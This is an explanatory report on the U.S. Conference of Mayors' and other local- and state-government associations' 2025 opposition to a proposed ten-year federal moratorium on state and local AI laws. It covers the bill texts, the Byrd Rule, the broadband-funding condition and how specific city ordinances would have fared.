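# The U.S. Conference of Mayors' opposition to the 2025 federal moratorium on state and local AI laws

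## What the moratorium would have done, and who speaks for local government

On May 22, 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives passed a budget bill, H.R. 1, that would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing most of their laws on artificial intelligence (AI) for ten years. On June 26, the U.S. Conference of Mayors (USCM) and five other associations of state and local governments asked Congress to remove this moratorium from the bill. The Senate removed it on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1.

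### Preemption by way of a budget bill

Congress can preempt, or displace, the laws of states and their "political subdivisions," such as cities and counties, in a single provision. Weil (2025), in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, named two near precedents for the moratorium. The Internet Tax Freedom Act preempted state and local taxes on internet access, and the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 preempted state economic regulation of airline fares, routes and services. Both were much narrower than the moratorium, which would have covered a technology that employers, landlords, insurers and police departments all use. Congress had also passed no general AI law to replace the state and local laws it proposed to suspend.

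An ordinary bill of that kind needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the Republicans held 53 seats. Budget reconciliation, a procedure created in 1974 for changing spending and tax law, avoids this problem because the Senate limits debate on reconciliation bills, so a simple majority can pass them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) quotes a Senate manual on how such bills became "attractive vehicles" in the 1980s for provisions that had nothing to do with the budget. Weil thought the moratorium almost certainly lacked the votes to pass on its own, and suspected that this was why its sponsors put it in a reconciliation bill. A provision can also escape notice in a large tax bill. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* noted that taxes and spending drew far more attention in the House than the moratorium.

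The Byrd Rule restricts such riders in the Senate. It is named after Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, who complained in 1985 of 122 extraneous items in a single reconciliation bill. Two of its six tests mattered here. A provision must change federal spending or revenue, or set the terms and conditions on which the government spends or collects money, and its effect on the budget must not be "merely incidental" to some other policy. Any senator can object to a provision that fails a test, and the Senate then removes it and keeps the rest of the bill, unless 60 senators vote to waive the rule. In practice, the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough in 2025, reviews the text beforehand and advises which parts have to go. The rule does not apply in the House, so the House could pass a flat ban and leave the Senate to make it comply.

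### The House text

The moratorium was subsection (c) of Section 43201. According to the copy in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), it would have barred every state and political subdivision from enforcing its own rules "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". The ban would have lasted ten years from the day the bill became law. The two preceding subsections would have given the Department of Commerce $500 million, available until September 2034, to replace its aging computer systems with commercial AI and to improve their security.

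The moratorium would have restricted the enforcement of state and local AI laws. A city council could still have passed an ordinance on software that sets rents, for example, but the city could not have fined anyone under it until 2035. Existing AI laws would have been unenforceable for the same period.

The wording about interstate commerce was added late, IAPP reported, and it may have mattered a good deal to governments that use AI. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a white paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, judged how likely each of a sample of state laws was to be preempted. Rules for a government's own conduct seemed fairly safe. California requires yearly analyses of the threat that generative AI poses to its critical infrastructure, and New Hampshire forbids its agencies to use AI to manipulate or surveil the public. Haykel thought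 both laws would probably survive, since neither appears to regulate AI in commerce. Haykel was less sure about a Maine law against facial surveillance by public employees, because it also forbids agreements with outside parties. On that reading, a city could have told its own staff how to use AI, but its terms for vendors would have been less secure. Dowdall and Conover, in *Congress considers moratorium on state and local AI lawmaking*, an article for the National Association of Counties (NACo), listed procurement among the counties' concerns.

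The bill took its definition of "artificial intelligence" from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which describes a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The bill defined an AI system as any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs on such technology "in whole or in part".

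The definition of an automated decision system was broader. It covered any computation based on machine learning, AI, data analytics or statistical modeling that produces "a simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation" and materially influences or replaces a human decision. A formula that scores rental applicants using the records of past tenants would qualify even if it used no AI. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, warned that states might lose oversight of insurance algorithms and utility rate models. Her memo, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, concerns the Senate version, which kept this definition. Haykel thought the wording might also cover social media algorithms.

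The bill then listed what states and cities could go on enforcing:

- **Laws that ease deployment.** The "primary purpose and effect" of the law had to be to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline licensing, permitting, zoning, procurement and similar procedures in its favor.
- **Generally applicable laws.** A state or city could not impose substantive requirements on AI as to design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability, taxes or anything else, unless federal law imposed them or a generally applicable law did. Such a law had to treat AI in the same way as other systems that do a comparable job.
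- **Cost-based fees.** A fee or bond had to be reasonable, reflect costs and fall equally on comparable systems without AI.
- **Criminal penalties.** Any provision stayed in force to the extent that breaking it was a crime. A city that relied on civil fines would have gained nothing from this.

The bill joined the first three items in this list with "and", and only the fourth with "or". Read literally, this meant that to qualify under the first three, a law had to promote AI, add no special requirements and charge no improper fee. An ordinary consumer protection statute would fail the first test because it does not promote AI. Defenders of the moratorium often claimed that generally applicable laws were exempt, but Weil concluded that the text did not support this.

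The moratorium's defenders plainly meant the exceptions to be separate. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said at a House hearing that states could still use laws against fraud and deception that do not single out AI. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* treats the exceptions as separate. It adds that courts presume against preemption when a text is ambiguous, so they might have confined the ban to laws directly about AI. That is a reasonable guess about what a judge would do, but Weil has the better case on the wording alone. A later five-year compromise put an "or" between the first two items, which suggests that its drafters had seen the problem.

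Haykel read the exceptions generously, treating each as a separate ground on which a law could survive, and still found that the moratorium would block many laws. Haykel rated as likely to be blocked an Illinois law that prohibits employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups and requires them to tell employees when they use it. A Utah law that requires businesses to disclose generative AI to consumers in certain circumstances got the same rating. Haykel rated it "possible" that the Texas privacy statute would be blocked, because it gives people the right to opt out of automated profiling that leads to significant decisions about them. A court might have spared the statute because it is not an AI law by name.

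### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

The House version was vulnerable under the Byrd Rule because its two halves were unrelated. One half funded computers for the Department of Commerce, and the other suspended state and local AI laws across the country. Weil wrote that it "strains credulity" to call the second a necessary condition of the first. He pointed to MacDonough's 2021 advice against raising the federal minimum wage through reconciliation. The Congressional Budget Office had found that the increase would have large effects on the budget, but MacDonough considered them incidental to a change in labor policy. A ban on AI laws had a much weaker connection to federal spending than the minimum wage increase did.

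A condition on a grant is easier to defend. According to the Congressional Research Service, rules on who may receive federal money usually count as "terms and conditions". So Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, attached the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for extending internet access. Congress created BEAD in 2021, and the Department of Commerce makes its grants to 56 states and territories.

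Cruz's first text, which the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reprints in full, added $500 million to BEAD and let recipients spend program money on AI infrastructure as well as broadband. In return, the Department of Commerce could not commit BEAD money to a state or political subdivision that enforced its AI laws. States had to certify that they complied, and the department could withdraw grants from those that did not. The text kept the ten-year term and nearly the same definitions, but it dropped the exception for criminal penalties. It also removed the equal-treatment test from the exception for generally applicable laws and added "a body of common law" as an example of such laws.

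BEAD grants go to the states, but the condition also covered cities and other political subdivisions, so a mayor might have had to set aside an ordinance for the sake of a grant the governor had applied for.

Accounts of the Senate text date it to either June 5 or June 25 because there were two versions. Democratic senators asking Cruz for a formal committee session, in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee, refer to the text "you released on June 5, 2025". Dowdall and Conover date the Senate version to June 25, when Cruz published a revision, according to the Center for American Progress (2025) in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage*. The revision renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", though it still lasted ten years. It also fixed a flaw in the June 5 text, which had kept a freestanding ban, much like the one in the House bill, alongside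 the funding condition. The new wording tied the ban to governments that received money after the bill became law. Cruz's announcement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*, called the result an "optional $500 million state AI program" that would leave a state's technology-neutral laws alone. Opponents replied that the condition applied to the whole $42.45 billion.

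MacDonough had by then cleared the provision once. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025) dates the announcement to Saturday, June 21, so Cruz's staff had shown her the new wording before publishing it. According to Cantwell's account in The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in 'big, beautiful bill'*, she asked Cruz to rewrite it on the night of June 25. Arnold and Bullock (2025) say in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that the likely reason was the provision's effect on BEAD money that Congress had already provided.

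Arnold and Bullock saw a second defect. A promise not to enforce AI laws is a proper condition of a grant, they argued, but the text was written as a prohibition, and courts have let private companies rely on similar language in the Airline Deregulation Act. An AI company could have sued to block a state law, or raised the moratorium as a defense when a state sued it. Such rights are hard to describe as a condition of the grant because the company is not a party to it. *Senate Says AI Is In, Some Spectrum Parts Out Of Budget Bill* (Bublé, 2025) reported on June 27 that MacDonough had cleared another revision. She had apparently not ruled on Arnold and Bullock's objection when she did so, but her approval meant the provision needed only a simple majority.

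### The six signatories

The copy of the joint letter to congressional leaders that NASCIO (2025) published is dated June 26, a day after Cruz released his revision. Six organizations signed the letter, including three whose names are easy to mix up. USCM represents the mayors of larger cities. The National League of Cities (NLC) represents cities, towns and villages, so both groups cover large cities. NACo represents counties.

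The six signatories said that together they represent 50 states, 3,069 counties and 19,000 cities, but they did not give separate figures for each organization. The table therefore shows the total for each level of government, not the membership of any one organization.

| Organization | Whom it represents | Total for that level | Who signed as its head |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Conference of Mayors (USCM) | Mayors of larger cities | Part of the 19,000 cities | Tom Cochran |
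| National League of Cities (NLC) | Cities, towns and villages | 19,000 cities | Clarence E. Anthony |
| National Association of Counties (NACo) | Counties | 3,069 counties | Matthew Chase |
| International City/County Management Association | Professional managers of cities and counties | Cities and counties, as above | Julia Novak |
| The Council of State Governments | State governments | 50 states | David Adkins |
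| National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) | Officials in charge of state information technology | 50 states | Doug Robinson |

All six signers were permanent heads of staff. They signed as executive directors, most of them also as chief executives, and none signed as a mayor, county commissioner or governor. Two of the six organizations represent states, not local governments. Those two signatures had practical weight because states would have had to choose between the broadband money and their AI laws.

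## What the mayors and their allies put on record

Tom Cochran, who signed the joint letter for USCM, runs its staff. The mayors set its policy by voting on resolutions, mostly at an annual meeting in June. The 2025 meeting, in Tampa, Florida, ended on June 22, four days before the date of the joint letter.

### How USCM adopts a policy

Any member mayor can propose a resolution. It goes first to a standing committee, where only that committee's members vote, and then to a business session of the whole Conference on the last morning of the meeting. Under the voting rules in the U.S. Conference of Mayors' draft agenda, *The 93rd Annual Meeting of The United States Conference of Mayors* (2025), each member city has one vote, regardless of size. A mayor who has to miss the session can send a city official to vote but not to speak in the debate.

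Resolutions that pass become USCM's official policy and guide its lobbying for the following year. USCM can also adopt resolutions between annual meetings. Its executive committee adopted an emergency resolution on the Defense Production Act by conference call in March 2020, and the mayors passed one against tariffs on Canada and Mexico at their winter meeting in 2025. USCM's index lists these resolutions separately, and none concerns AI. The mayors' policy on the moratorium came from the annual meeting in Tampa.

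### The committee vote in Tampa

The Technology and Innovation committee met for an hour on the afternoon of June 19, with Larry Klein, the mayor of Sunnyvale, California, as acting chair. It advanced four resolutions, which the U.S. Conference of Mayors said that day were on "local AI regulation, cybersecurity, semiconductors, and rental compliance software". The full vote was due on Sunday, June 22.

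The announcement describes the AI resolution only as "local AI regulation". Its date makes the moratorium the most likely subject, but a resolution under that heading could also have advised cities on what to regulate.

Proposals were due May 20, two days before the House passed H.R. 1 and more than two weeks before Senator Cruz tied the moratorium to broadband funding. The mayors who drafted the AI resolution could therefore have objected to a flat ban but not to the funding condition, unless the committee amended their text in Tampa.

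On June 22 the Conference adopted what it called "a slate of policy resolutions". Its announcement, the U.S. Conference of Mayors' *San Diego (CA) Mayor Todd Gloria and Lincoln (NE) Mayor Leirion Gaylor* (2025), mostly covers a resolution on immigration enforcement, then lists energy, housing, the environment, transportation and the economy. The committee's AI resolution was probably part of the slate, since it was due for a vote that morning, but the announcement does not mention AI. A committee of mayors did endorse a resolution on local AI regulation a week before USCM signed the joint letter.

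The moratorium does not seem to have been a priority in Tampa. The draft agenda included an hour on "Opportunities and Pitfalls in the Reconciliation Bill", with speakers on state and local tax deductions, housing, Opportunity Zones, municipal bonds and cuts to health care. The mayor of Akron, Ohio, was also to discuss preemption, but of gun laws rather than AI laws. The organizers had not assigned a speaker to AI, though somebody may have raised it from the floor.

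### Did USCM write a letter of its own?

USCM wrote to Congress on its own about other parts of the bill. On March 31, before the moratorium existed, it sent the leaders of both chambers a letter about the coming rewrite of the 2017 tax law (U.S. Conference of Mayors, 2025). On May 9, its president, Mayor Andrew Ginther of Columbus, Ohio, and Cochran wrote to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which approved the moratorium later that month. According to USCM's announcement of the letter (U.S. Conference of Mayors, 2025), they asked members to protect Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes.

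The U.S. Conference of Mayors' *Monthly Archives* (2025) list fourteen items for June, none of them a comparable letter on AI. The only letter listed is a complaint to the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security about a list of "sanctuary jurisdictions". On June 26, the date of the joint letter, USCM publicized mayors' comments on falling crime. The July page lists nothing about the Senate vote.

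In public, USCM argued against the moratorium through a coalition. The detailed case that bears its name is shared with five other organizations. USCM worked through a coalition again in December 2025, when it joined four other associations in NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework*. Its lobbyists may also have argued against the moratorium in private, which a list of press releases might not show.

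### The guide made with Google

The U.S. Conference of Mayors' longest publication on AI that month was *Building Your City's AI Strategy* (2025), a manual for cities that want to use more AI. It came out of a partnership with Google, which sells AI to governments and is one of USCM's corporate "Platinum Partners". A Google manager was also on the program in Tampa, on a panel called "Artificial Intelligence Powering a New Era of American Innovation".

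The guide explains how to hold a one-day workshop for city staff, "with the goal of increasing AI use to better deliver city services". The city first surveys its employees about their most time-consuming tasks and their worries, such as job security, accuracy and bias. At the workshop, departments pick tasks that AI might take over. An hour in the afternoon covers ethics, law and security, including how to keep a person in charge of critical decisions. In the last hour, the participants agree on guiding principles and outline a strategy. A first draft of the strategy should be ready four to six weeks later. It might include an approval process for new AI projects, a use policy and a checklist for assessing bias.

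An appendix describes what thirteen cities had already done:

- **Boston** tells employees to check the facts in AI-generated text, disclose that they used AI and keep private data out of it.
- **Seattle** vets generative AI tools before the city acquires them, with attention to intellectual property and data protection.
- **San José** wrote early guidelines for its staff, which Austin used as the basis for its own standards.
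- **Detroit** has invited AI proposals in all its requests for bids since December 2024.

The guide is good evidence that the mayors wanted more AI in city government and expected to set rules for it. It is much weaker evidence of their views on regulating private companies, because the appendix covers how cities use and buy AI, not rules for landlords or employers. Haykel thought rules for a government's own staff were the most likely to survive the moratorium. Klein's example in Tampa was also about a city's own use of AI. Sunnyvale uses it to translate its council meetings live into 60 languages.

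### The League's letter of June 6

The National League of Cities (NLC, 2025) had sent the Senate its objection almost three weeks before the joint letter. It wrote to the two Senate leaders, copied every senator, and began by praising parts of the House bill. The bill kept the tax exemption for municipal bonds, which NLC called "the lifeblood of local infrastructure". It also raised the cap on the deduction for state and local taxes, improved the tax credit for low-income housing, and extended Opportunity Zones, which give tax breaks for investment in poorer areas. NLC wanted the Senate to keep these provisions.

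NLC then asked the Senate to restore clean energy tax credits that cities can collect as direct payments, protect grants that local governments had already won, remove the moratorium, and limit the cuts to Medicaid. The moratorium was one of several concerns for NLC, which was bargaining over a large bill in which its members had a good deal to gain.

In a single paragraph on AI, NLC made three arguments against the moratorium. It called the moratorium an intrusion into state and local authority that might interfere with procurement, governance and the "basic operation of governmental functions". It said that without a comprehensive federal AI law, the moratorium would leave local governments less able to protect themselves and their residents. It also argued that the provision "lacks a direct nexus to the federal budget" and had to be removed for the bill to comply with the Byrd Rule.

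NLC's letter addressed the House text and did not discuss broadband grants, although Cruz had released his first version the day before. Weil's analysis suggests that NLC's procedural argument was strong against the House text.

The National League of Cities (2025) gave the moratorium less prominence when it publicized the letter on June 16. It listed all four changes and added statements from its president, Mayor Steve Patterson of Athens, Ohio, and its chief executive, Clarence Anthony. Neither mentioned AI. Patterson spoke about solar panels, electric vehicles and geothermal heating for a fire station, and Anthony spoke about grants and Medicaid.

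### The joint letter of June 26

The six organizations addressed their single-subject joint letter to House Speaker Mike Johnson, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and the two Democratic leaders, Hakeem Jeffries and Charles Schumer, and copied it to every member of both chambers. Including the House mattered because it would have to vote again on any Senate changes.

According to the text NASCIO published, the signatories urged Congress to remove the moratorium from the reconciliation bill and "to oppose any future attempts to preempt state and local governments" on AI. In their opening paragraph, they also objected to making "any federal funds" conditional on compliance with such a moratorium.

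The signatories were responding to Cruz's rewrite when they argued that the funding condition would penalize communities that depend on technology funding, "particularly rural and underserved areas". They listed telemedicine, distance learning, precision agriculture and online commerce among the things at stake. They did not name BEAD, and their wording would also have applied if Cruz had moved the condition to another grant. Precision agriculture is not an obvious concern for the mayors of larger cities. The passage reflects the interests of the counties and states in the coalition, and it was probably also meant for senators from rural states.

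The signatories discussed the value of local regulation only briefly in the letter. They said they were "enthusiastic" about AI and were already bringing it into traffic systems, permitting and public safety. They called state and local regulation so far "highly measured and selective". They also warned that a ten-year pause would remove tools for protecting residents and managing risk, "particularly in the likely absence of federal statutes", but gave no example of a law that would be lost.

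They also overstated the moratorium. The letter describes a restriction on "enacting any policy or law regarding AI", but both versions restricted enforcement and contained exceptions. A senator who favored the moratorium could easily have pointed this out, though the practical difference for a city would have been small.

NACo gave its own members a more careful account. Dowdall and Conover told counties that the provision concerned enforcement, summarized three of the exceptions and explained how the Senate had changed the text. They argued that the more counties use AI, the greater their obligation to protect residents' data and privacy. They also pointed out that federal law set no standard for AI or for related matters such as children's online safety. They saw counties largely as partners of their state governments in overseeing AI, rather than as independent regulators. They asked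 nothing of Congress and promised only to monitor the provision.

| | NLC letter, June 6 | NACo article, June 25 or later | Joint letter, June 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version discussed | House | House and Senate | Any ten-year moratorium in the bill |
| Lack of a federal AI law | Raised | Raised | Raised |
| Effect on procurement | Raised | Raised | Not raised |
| Byrd Rule | Says the moratorium would violate it | Reports the parliamentarian's approval | Not raised |
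| Conditions on federal money | Not raised | Describes them | Opposes them for all federal funds |
| Future preemption | Not raised | Not raised | Opposes it |

The joint letter dropped NLC's Byrd Rule argument, and the signatories did not explain why. The most likely reason is that the parliamentarian was already reviewing Cruz's revisions, and it was her role, not the four leaders', to advise on the question. The argument also would not have supported the letter's second request, because an objection based on budget procedure gives no reason to oppose preemption in an ordinary bill.

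It is harder to explain why the letter dropped the procurement argument, which NLC and NACo had both used. Procurement was where the moratorium would have most directly affected a city government's daily work. The letter expresses both the signatories' enthusiasm for AI and their demand for authority over it, but doesn't explicitly connect them. The procurement argument would have done so, because a city that buys software to sort permit applications has an immediate interest in setting terms for the vendor.

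The second request committed USCM to more than NLC had asked for on June 6. NLC wanted Congress to remove one provision from one bill, and it complained in part that Congress had no AI law of its own to offer. The joint letter makes the same complaint, but its request makes no exception for a bill that would supply one. Taken literally, it would have Congress reject a detailed federal AI law if that law displaced even a few local rules, though the signatories may have meant only to discourage another moratorium.

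## The arguments for local authority, and the case against them

The local-government letters make four arguments against the moratorium: it overrode state and local authority, it left residents without protection, it could interfere with cities' own purchasing and operations, and the Senate's funding condition penalized rural and underserved places.

On June 9, 2025, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), five other national associations and more than 150 state and local business groups sent the Senate a letter supporting the ten-year moratorium. The signers included the chambers of commerce of San Jose, San Diego and Phoenix, so opinion within the cities was divided. After the moratorium failed, another coalition asked Congress for a temporary version in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026).

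### Whose authority?

The six signatories of the joint letter argued that state and local governments can regulate new technology "in ways that best serve their communities". Because the moratorium would have stopped those governments from doing so for ten years, the signatories called it a "significant overreach into state and local authority".

Congress has the power to displace state law, so "overreach" here is a judgment about good government. The moratorium's supporters replied on the same ground. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that companies want to sell one product nationwide, so strict rules in one state limit what people can buy in states that chose not to regulate. People in Wyoming cannot vote for California's legislators, and the 2026 coalition warned that a few states could end up setting "de facto national standards", which it said "undermines democratic accountability".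 Cruz made the same point in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, a one-page summary of his revised text.

This reply is strong against laws on how companies build AI. Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* lists a California law that requires developers of generative AI to describe their training data on their websites. Once a company posts that description for California, people everywhere can read it. The reply is much weaker against an ordinance on how landlords in Minneapolis set rents, because few people outside the city would feel its effects. The moratorium treated both kinds of law alike. The signatories could have used this difference to defend city ordinances in particular, but they defended state and local authority as a whole, perhaps because two of the six organizations represent states.

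### Would residents have lost protection?

NLC and the joint letter's signatories both pointed out that Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law, and the signatories thought it was unlikely to do so soon. If AI can harm residents, a moratorium that blocked state and local rules against that harm would have removed their protection without replacing it.

Supporters replied that many other laws would still apply. The 2026 coalition wrote that under temporary preemption "existing laws and federal agencies continue to apply". According to a law firm's note on the House bill, *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort* (2025), the moratorium did not appear intended to affect neutral laws, such as general privacy statutes, that treat AI and other systems the same way. Weil's reading of the exceptions casts doubt on whether the text achieved this. Even if it did, legislators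 often pass a specific law because they doubt that a general one covers the harm. Montana, for example, lets a political candidate sue over an undisclosed deepfake (a realistic fake made with AI) distributed within 60 days of an election. The House text would have spared criminal penalties for the same conduct, but Cantwell concluded that the moratorium would have blocked such civil remedies.

The Chamber also argued that a moratorium would give Congress time to write "tailored regulations" for the whole country. But the provision set no deadline for Congress, and the ban would have lasted ten years whether or not Congress acted. The ban might even have made a federal law less likely, since companies that face conflicting state laws have a reason to ask Congress for a national one. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned of "no ability for states to act, and no national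 policy as a backstop" in an op-ed quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

The 2026 coalition asked for less, seeking to preempt only "certain" state laws for "a limited period", but it didn't name the laws or say how many years the period would last. Seven months after the joint letter, the coalition was still asking Congress to develop a national framework, so the signatories' prediction had been correct so far.

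### How large was the patchwork?

The Chamber's main evidence was that legislators had introduced "more than 1,000 AI-related bills" at the state and local level in 2025. It gave no source for this figure and no separate count for cities and counties.

Most bills never become law. Twenty-eight states and the Virgin Islands had adopted or enacted just over 75 AI-related measures in 2025 by June 26, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures in Axios' *State AI pause heads for Senate floor showdown* (2025). Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reports nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more proposed. If the count of enacted measures and the count of proposals cover roughly the same kinds of measure, fewer than one bill in ten had passed by that date.

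The evidence on costs was also thin. The Chamber cited its own 2024 report, in which a quarter of small business owners said that legal or compliance concerns kept them from using AI tools, and most worried that other states' laws would raise their compliance and litigation costs. These answers don't measure what state AI laws actually cost. The Chamber also cited a forecast by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, but the Chamber did not estimate how much state laws would reduce that gain. Still, even Haykel, who criticized the moratorium as too broad, accepted that preemption could in principle prevent fragmented rules and spare smaller companies high compliance costs.

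The local governments documented their side no better. The joint letter offered no evidence that regulation had been "measured", and neither its signatories nor NLC named a single local law at risk. The small share of bills that became law gives their claim some support at the state level. For cities and counties, the most useful figure comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology, which found that only 21 of roughly 22,000 had public policies on their own use of AI, according to Route Fifty's *How local governments can prioritize responsible AI adoption* (2025). The figure doesn't cover rules for businesses, but it gives no sign of an extensive patchwork of local laws. It also suggests that few local governments had done much to protect their residents from AI.

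Better data could show how many state and local laws conflict and what they cost businesses, but not who should write them. The Chamber treated differences between states as a drawback. NCSL valued them as a way to "test and refine regulatory models through localized experimentation", in a letter quoted in *US House Passes 10-Year Ban on State and Local AI Laws*, an article on the Maryland Association of Counties' blog, Conduit Street. People who disagree about whether a single national market matters more than local self-government could disagree about preemption even if they agreed on what state laws cost businesses.

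### Three local measures under the House text

NLC's more practical argument was that the moratorium might block the rules cities set for the AI they buy and use.

Neither business letter discusses procurement. The best reply comes from Hillary Ronen, a former San Francisco supervisor who wants local governments to do more to oversee AI. She told Route Fifty that the federal government cannot force a city to buy AI, so a city could still use its purchasing power to influence which systems vendors offer. She also expected local governments to keep their powers over land use, though she cautioned that much would depend on the courts. Three kinds of local measure show how far the House text supports her view.

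#### AI that the city buys

In 2024, San Francisco passed an ordinance requiring its agencies to report the AI products they use, and the products' potential impacts, to a central repository.

None of the exceptions fits this ordinance well. Its main purpose is not to speed up the adoption of AI, and it requires documentation specifically for AI products. The exception for criminal penalties would help only if breaking the reporting rule were a crime. The ordinance would therefore have depended on a court finding that the ban did not cover it in the first place.

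Haykel expected New Hampshire's law on state agencies' use of AI to survive because it fell outside interstate commerce, but Cantwell listed it among the laws the moratorium would block. On her reading, a state could still have enforced rules for AI it developed itself, but not for commercial products it bought or used.

Haykel's reading seems better for San Francisco's ordinance. A product from an outside vendor has usually "entered into interstate commerce", but telling city staff to keep a list of such products hardly restricts the products themselves. A stricter rule would have been more likely to be struck down. Ronen's report, for example, suggests that cities could forbid their agencies to buy from vendors that refuse to disclose their training data and test results, which amounts to a condition on the vendor. If a court struck down such a rule, the city could still have asked for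 the same information before each purchase and declined to buy without it, but the council could no longer have required every department to do so.

#### Rent-setting software

San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis have banned the use of AI systems to set rents. Cantwell argued that these systems let landlords collude to raise rents, and she listed the three cities' bans among the laws the moratorium would preempt.

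She was probably right. Software that recommends a rent to a landlord meets the bill's definition of an automated decision system, even if it uses only ordinary statistics. A ban on its use is a restriction, and vendors sell such software across state lines.

The cities could have tried the exception for generally applicable laws, which requires a law to treat AI systems the same as comparable systems without AI. But the definition of automated decision systems includes most of the software a city might offer for comparison. An ordinance against landlords sharing confidential rent data by any means, including by telephone, would have had a better chance, because it regulates conduct. As written, the bans would probably have been unenforceable for ten years, except for any provisions that carried criminal penalties. It is uncertain how much of the bans the cities could have saved by rewriting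 them.

Under the supporters' reading, ordinary price-fixing laws would still have applied to landlords, so tenants would have kept some protection. But they would have lost the bans' simpler rule, which doesn't require a city to prove that landlords colluded. The bans would have been an obvious example for the mayors to use, since they are existing city laws with little effect outside those cities.

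#### Zoning for data centers

Prince William County, Virginia, voted in March 2025 to update its noise ordinance, partly to deal with the construction and operation of data centers. Local governments also use zoning to decide where data centers can go.

Conduit Street warned counties that the moratorium would restrict local zoning authority. Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability* makes the fullest argument for this view. It is a partisan report from August 2026 about Republicans who were then campaigning for local control of data centers. It notes that the bill's definition of an AI system includes any "hardware" or "utility" that uses AI even in part, which could cover equipment in a data center. The bill also exempted laws that streamline "permitting, routing, zoning" and similar procedures to help AI adoption.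 That exemption would have been unnecessary if zoning could never count as regulating AI.

That is a fair inference, but it does not show that the moratorium would have blocked ordinary zoning. A limit on noise at the property line regulates a building, regardless of what its computers do. A zoning rule for all data centers would treat one that stores bank records the same as one that trains AI models, as the exception for generally applicable laws required. Both rules would probably have survived, as Ronen expected. If a court read the exceptions as cumulative, as Weil did, the county would have had to argue that the ban did not cover land use at all.

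A rule that singled out AI data centers for extra permits, taxes or reports on their electricity use would have been at much greater risk of being blocked by the moratorium. NCSL had warned on May 13, 2025 that states would lose authority over the siting and operation of data centers, but it was responding to an earlier text that lacked the words about interstate commerce. Those words strengthened the case that zoning rules would survive, though it is unclear by how much, because a data center stays in one state but the computers inside it were probably shipped across state lines.

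### How much broadband money was at risk?

The argument about broadband appears only in the joint letter. Its signatories reasoned that rural and underserved areas may rely on federal technology funding, so withholding it over AI laws "unfairly penalizes" them.

Cruz replied that the condition was voluntary. According to his Senate Commerce Committee summary, only states that accepted a share of the new $500 million would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. That sum was 1.2% of the $42.45 billion Congress had already given BEAD. If Cruz was right, a state could refuse the new money and lose none of its existing broadband funding.

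The dispute depended on two technical terms. To "obligate" federal money is to commit it to a recipient, and to "deobligate" it is to withdraw that commitment. The Department of Commerce had already obligated the original BEAD money to the states, but no state had received its full award.

The Center for American Progress quoted the two main clauses of the June 25 text. Under subsection (p), once the bill became law, "no amounts made available to carry out this section may be obligated" for spending by a state, a political subdivision "or any other subgrantee" that broke the conditions. Subsection (q) banned the enforcement of AI laws by governments that had money obligated to them on or after that date. Cruz read the text to mean that the original $42.45 billion was safe because the department had obligated it earlier.

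Cantwell replied that the states had not yet obligated any of the money to the internet providers and contractors who would build the networks. Her example was Utah, which had $317 million in BEAD money and a law on disclosing generative AI. Even if Utah wanted none of the new funding, it would have had to certify that it complied with the moratorium. Until it did, she argued, it could not have passed any of the $317 million on to builders. The department could also have withdrawn the money and given it to states that complied.

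In *The AI Moratorium*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock and Arnold (2025) took the narrower view that subsections (p) and (q) affected only states that accepted new money. But the bill also let the department deobligate "grant funds" from any state that broke the moratorium, without distinguishing between old and new grants. A state that took even a small part of the $500 million and later broke the moratorium by accident could therefore have lost its whole BEAD award. A state that refused the new money faced a smaller risk. If the department withdrew its original grant for another reason, such as poor performance, the state would have had to accept the moratorium to get the money back.

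Bullock and Arnold wrote that the deobligation clause "clearly and unambiguously" covered all $42.45 billion. In a separate memo on the Byrd Rule, they called this the most likely reading, but not a certain one. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, also concluded that states could lose their existing awards. The administration made the program sound less optional than Cruz did. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs BEAD, wrote that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws". The bill could have done that only if every state took the money or had to comply anyway.

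Bullock and Arnold's reading of the June 25 text is the most convincing. It supports the joint letter's warning about existing broadband money, at least for states that accepted new funds, but not Cantwell's claim that every state's money would have been frozen.

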